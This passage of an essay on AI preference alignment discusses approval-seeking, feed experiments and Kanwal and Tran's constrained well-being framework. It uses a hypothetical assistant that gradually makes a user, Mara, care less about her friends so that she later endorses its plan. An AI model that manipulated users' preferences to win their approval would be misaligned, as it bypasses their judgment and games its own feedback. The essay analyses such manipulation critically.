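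OpenAI's Model Spec instructs the company's models to consider the intention behind a request as well as its wording, and not to flatter users. In October 2025 OpenAI added guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Both companies' stated aims therefore combine several of Gabriel's targets, though their systems may behave differently.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an Anthropic study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, used automated methods to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could lead people to make value judgments that weren't their own, or to act against their own values. One example is a user who asks what to say to a partner and sends Claude's wording unchanged. The study found a severe risk of distorted value judgments in roughly one conversation in 2,100, and of distorted actions in roughly one in 6,000. These are estimates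 of risk, because one can rarely tell from a transcript whether a judgment was really the user's own. Users also tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, which is a problem for anyone who trains a system on users' approval.

### When a system can change what it measures

A system that aims at people's approval can succeed by changing what they approve of. Social media feeds already affect choices that look deliberate. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a seven-week field experiment on X that randomly assigned people to the platform's curated feed or a chronological one. People with the curated feed began following conservative activists and kept following them after switching to the chronological feed. Anyone who later used the accounts these people followed to infer what they had wanted all along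 would be partly measuring the effect of the feed.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues treat a person's preferences as something a system's actions can change. Kanwal and Tran say in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that this analysis implies that familiar training methods each favour the preferences a person has at a particular time. Learning from demonstrations favours her early preferences, while learning from her feedback favours the ones she has after dealing with the system. Recommender systems favour what engages her at the moment.

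Carroll and colleagues also consider a very cautious rule that allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences in the model. This would prevent a system from making Mara into someone who approves of what it did. But the rule may allow very little besides doing nothing, which always passes. The assistant couldn't suggest cello lessons if any version of Mara in the model would consider them a waste of money.

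Kanwal and Tran try to allow some influence without allowing all of it. In their framework, a system estimates a person's well-being over a whole course of interaction and tries to increase it within five limits:

- **Inner coherence:** Her immediate wants, goals, commitments and values shouldn't conflict too much.
- **Reflective endorsement:** At the end, she shouldn't be too dissatisfied with how things went.
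- **Bounded influence:** Her preferences shouldn't move too far from where they would have been under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** The factual beliefs behind her preferences shouldn't become less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Endorsement is thus a limit, and well-being is what the system tries to increase. If τ is the course of interaction and θ_T is the person's preferences at its end, the limit is:

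D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here D measures her dissatisfaction, which is high if she would prefer some readily available alternative to what happened, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate.

Suppose Mara's assistant compares two plans for the year. In the first, the assistant reminds her about her friends and makes her phone a little harder to reach. In the second, it fills her feed with entertaining posts about the pleasures of being left alone, and she gradually stops caring about her friends. The figures are invented and run from 0 to 10.

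| Plan | Her attachment to friends in January | In December | Dissatisfaction by her January preferences | Dissatisfaction by her December preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support her friendships | 7 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Make her care less | 7 | 3 | 8 | 1 |

If the designers will tolerate a dissatisfaction of 2, only the second plan satisfies the endorsement limit. Mara is less satisfied with the first because she still cares about her friends and regrets the evenings when she neglected them. The first plan may well be better for her, but the system can't choose it because it is allowed to increase well-being only within the limits. A system that searches through many plans could find the second one because it leads to fewer complaints, without anyone intending this result.

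The other limits have to rule out the second plan, but they don't do so reliably. Inner coherence favours it, since Mara would feel less conflict about scrolling if she no longer cared about her friends. Epistemic integrity counts against the plan if the posts give her false beliefs, such as that her friends are tired of her, but not if everything she reads is true and only her tastes change.

Bounded influence is more promising. Suppose Mara's attachment would have stayed at 7 under the baseline, but falls by a third of a point each month under the second plan. By December it is 4 points below the baseline, and the twelve monthly gaps add up to 26. A limit of 20 on this total would exclude the plan, but a limit of 30 wouldn't. The total also depends on timing, because a sudden drop of 4 points in December would produce a total of only 4.

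Kanwal and Tran add another limit, which they define as a restriction on the size of the gap at any one time, though they describe it as a restriction on the speed of change. A limit of half a point would stop the second plan in its second month. It would also stop a plan that made Mara care much more about her friends, because the gap is measured without regard to direction.

The result then depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the feed Mara uses now, and that feed would weaken her friendships just as much, the gap is zero and the second plan passes. Kanwal and Tran say the right baseline varies, and for an educational system it might be a human tutor. They also accept that using no intervention as the baseline works badly when a person's present preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. For someone like Hill's deferential wife, a strict limit on influence would help preserve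 the deference she learned growing up.

Keeping options open might be the best protection for Mara, since friends she has neglected for a year may not come back. But this limit applies mainly when the system is unsure what she wants, so it would not constrain a system that is wrongly confident. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for the limit, and they acknowledge open questions, including how to measure dissatisfaction and how much of it to tolerate.

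One possible repair is to require that Mara's January preferences also accept the plan. That would exclude the second plan but, like the cautious rule, it would let her present self veto changes she might later be very glad of. A milder version would let her January self decide which kinds of influence to allow. She might accept suggestions, arguments and new experiences, but not a feed that influences her without her noticing. Her consent would then cover the method and leave the result open. As with Mele's Beth, her gratitude afterwards would count for little if the method had bypassed her judgment.

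### Paternalism and leaving the choice open

A system that aims at Mara's ideal preferences or interests may sound paternalistic, because it seems designed to interfere with her choices for her own good. She is an adult, and she may spend her evenings badly if she likes. She might also reasonably suspect that a company's idea of her better self reflects the tastes of its staff. Refusing to help her spread a rumour about her brother is different, because it protects him.

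A system that followed her clicks would also favour some of her desires over others, and its designers may profit from the ones it strengthens. If she has asked for help with her evenings, designers who build a feed to keep her scrolling show her no more respect than if they locked her out of it.

A better reply is that a system can use its predictions about Mara without imposing them. It can ask her, defer to her answer, or set out the options and leave the choice to her. Khambatta and colleagues suggest letting people tell a platform how often to recommend certain kinds of content, even if their clicks suggest a different preference. Brown similarly wants recommender systems that users can control and that explain their recommendations. With an explanation, Mara could object that she reads angry threads because they annoy her, not because she enjoys them.

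But asking can also influence desires. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and doesn't discover that she would rather paint until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. The question may help to create the desire it seems to uncover. A system that asked Mara every week whether she was happy in law might talk her out of her job. But she can notice and resist a question more easily than a change in her feed, and she can say she is tired of being asked.

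Deferring to Mara also requires deciding when to ask her. At breakfast she will keep the lock on her phone, and at ten at night she will want it off. The assistant could look for an arrangement she accepts at both times. For example, the phone might unlock ten minutes after she asks, with a note that her friend came home from hospital today. At night she still gets her feed if she wants it, and at breakfast she may think a ten-minute wait is usually enough. If she finds the note manipulative, she can remove it.

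Some conflicts have no such compromise. If Mara wants to send her resignation at midnight but would be horrified by it in the morning, the assistant has to either send the message or hold it. Holding it until breakfast is probably right if she can still resign then, because the delay would do her little harm and sending the message might lose her the job. The case for waiting is much weaker if the firm's offer of a generous severance payment expires at midnight. The assistant should then tell her what she could gain and lose, and send the message if she still wants to.
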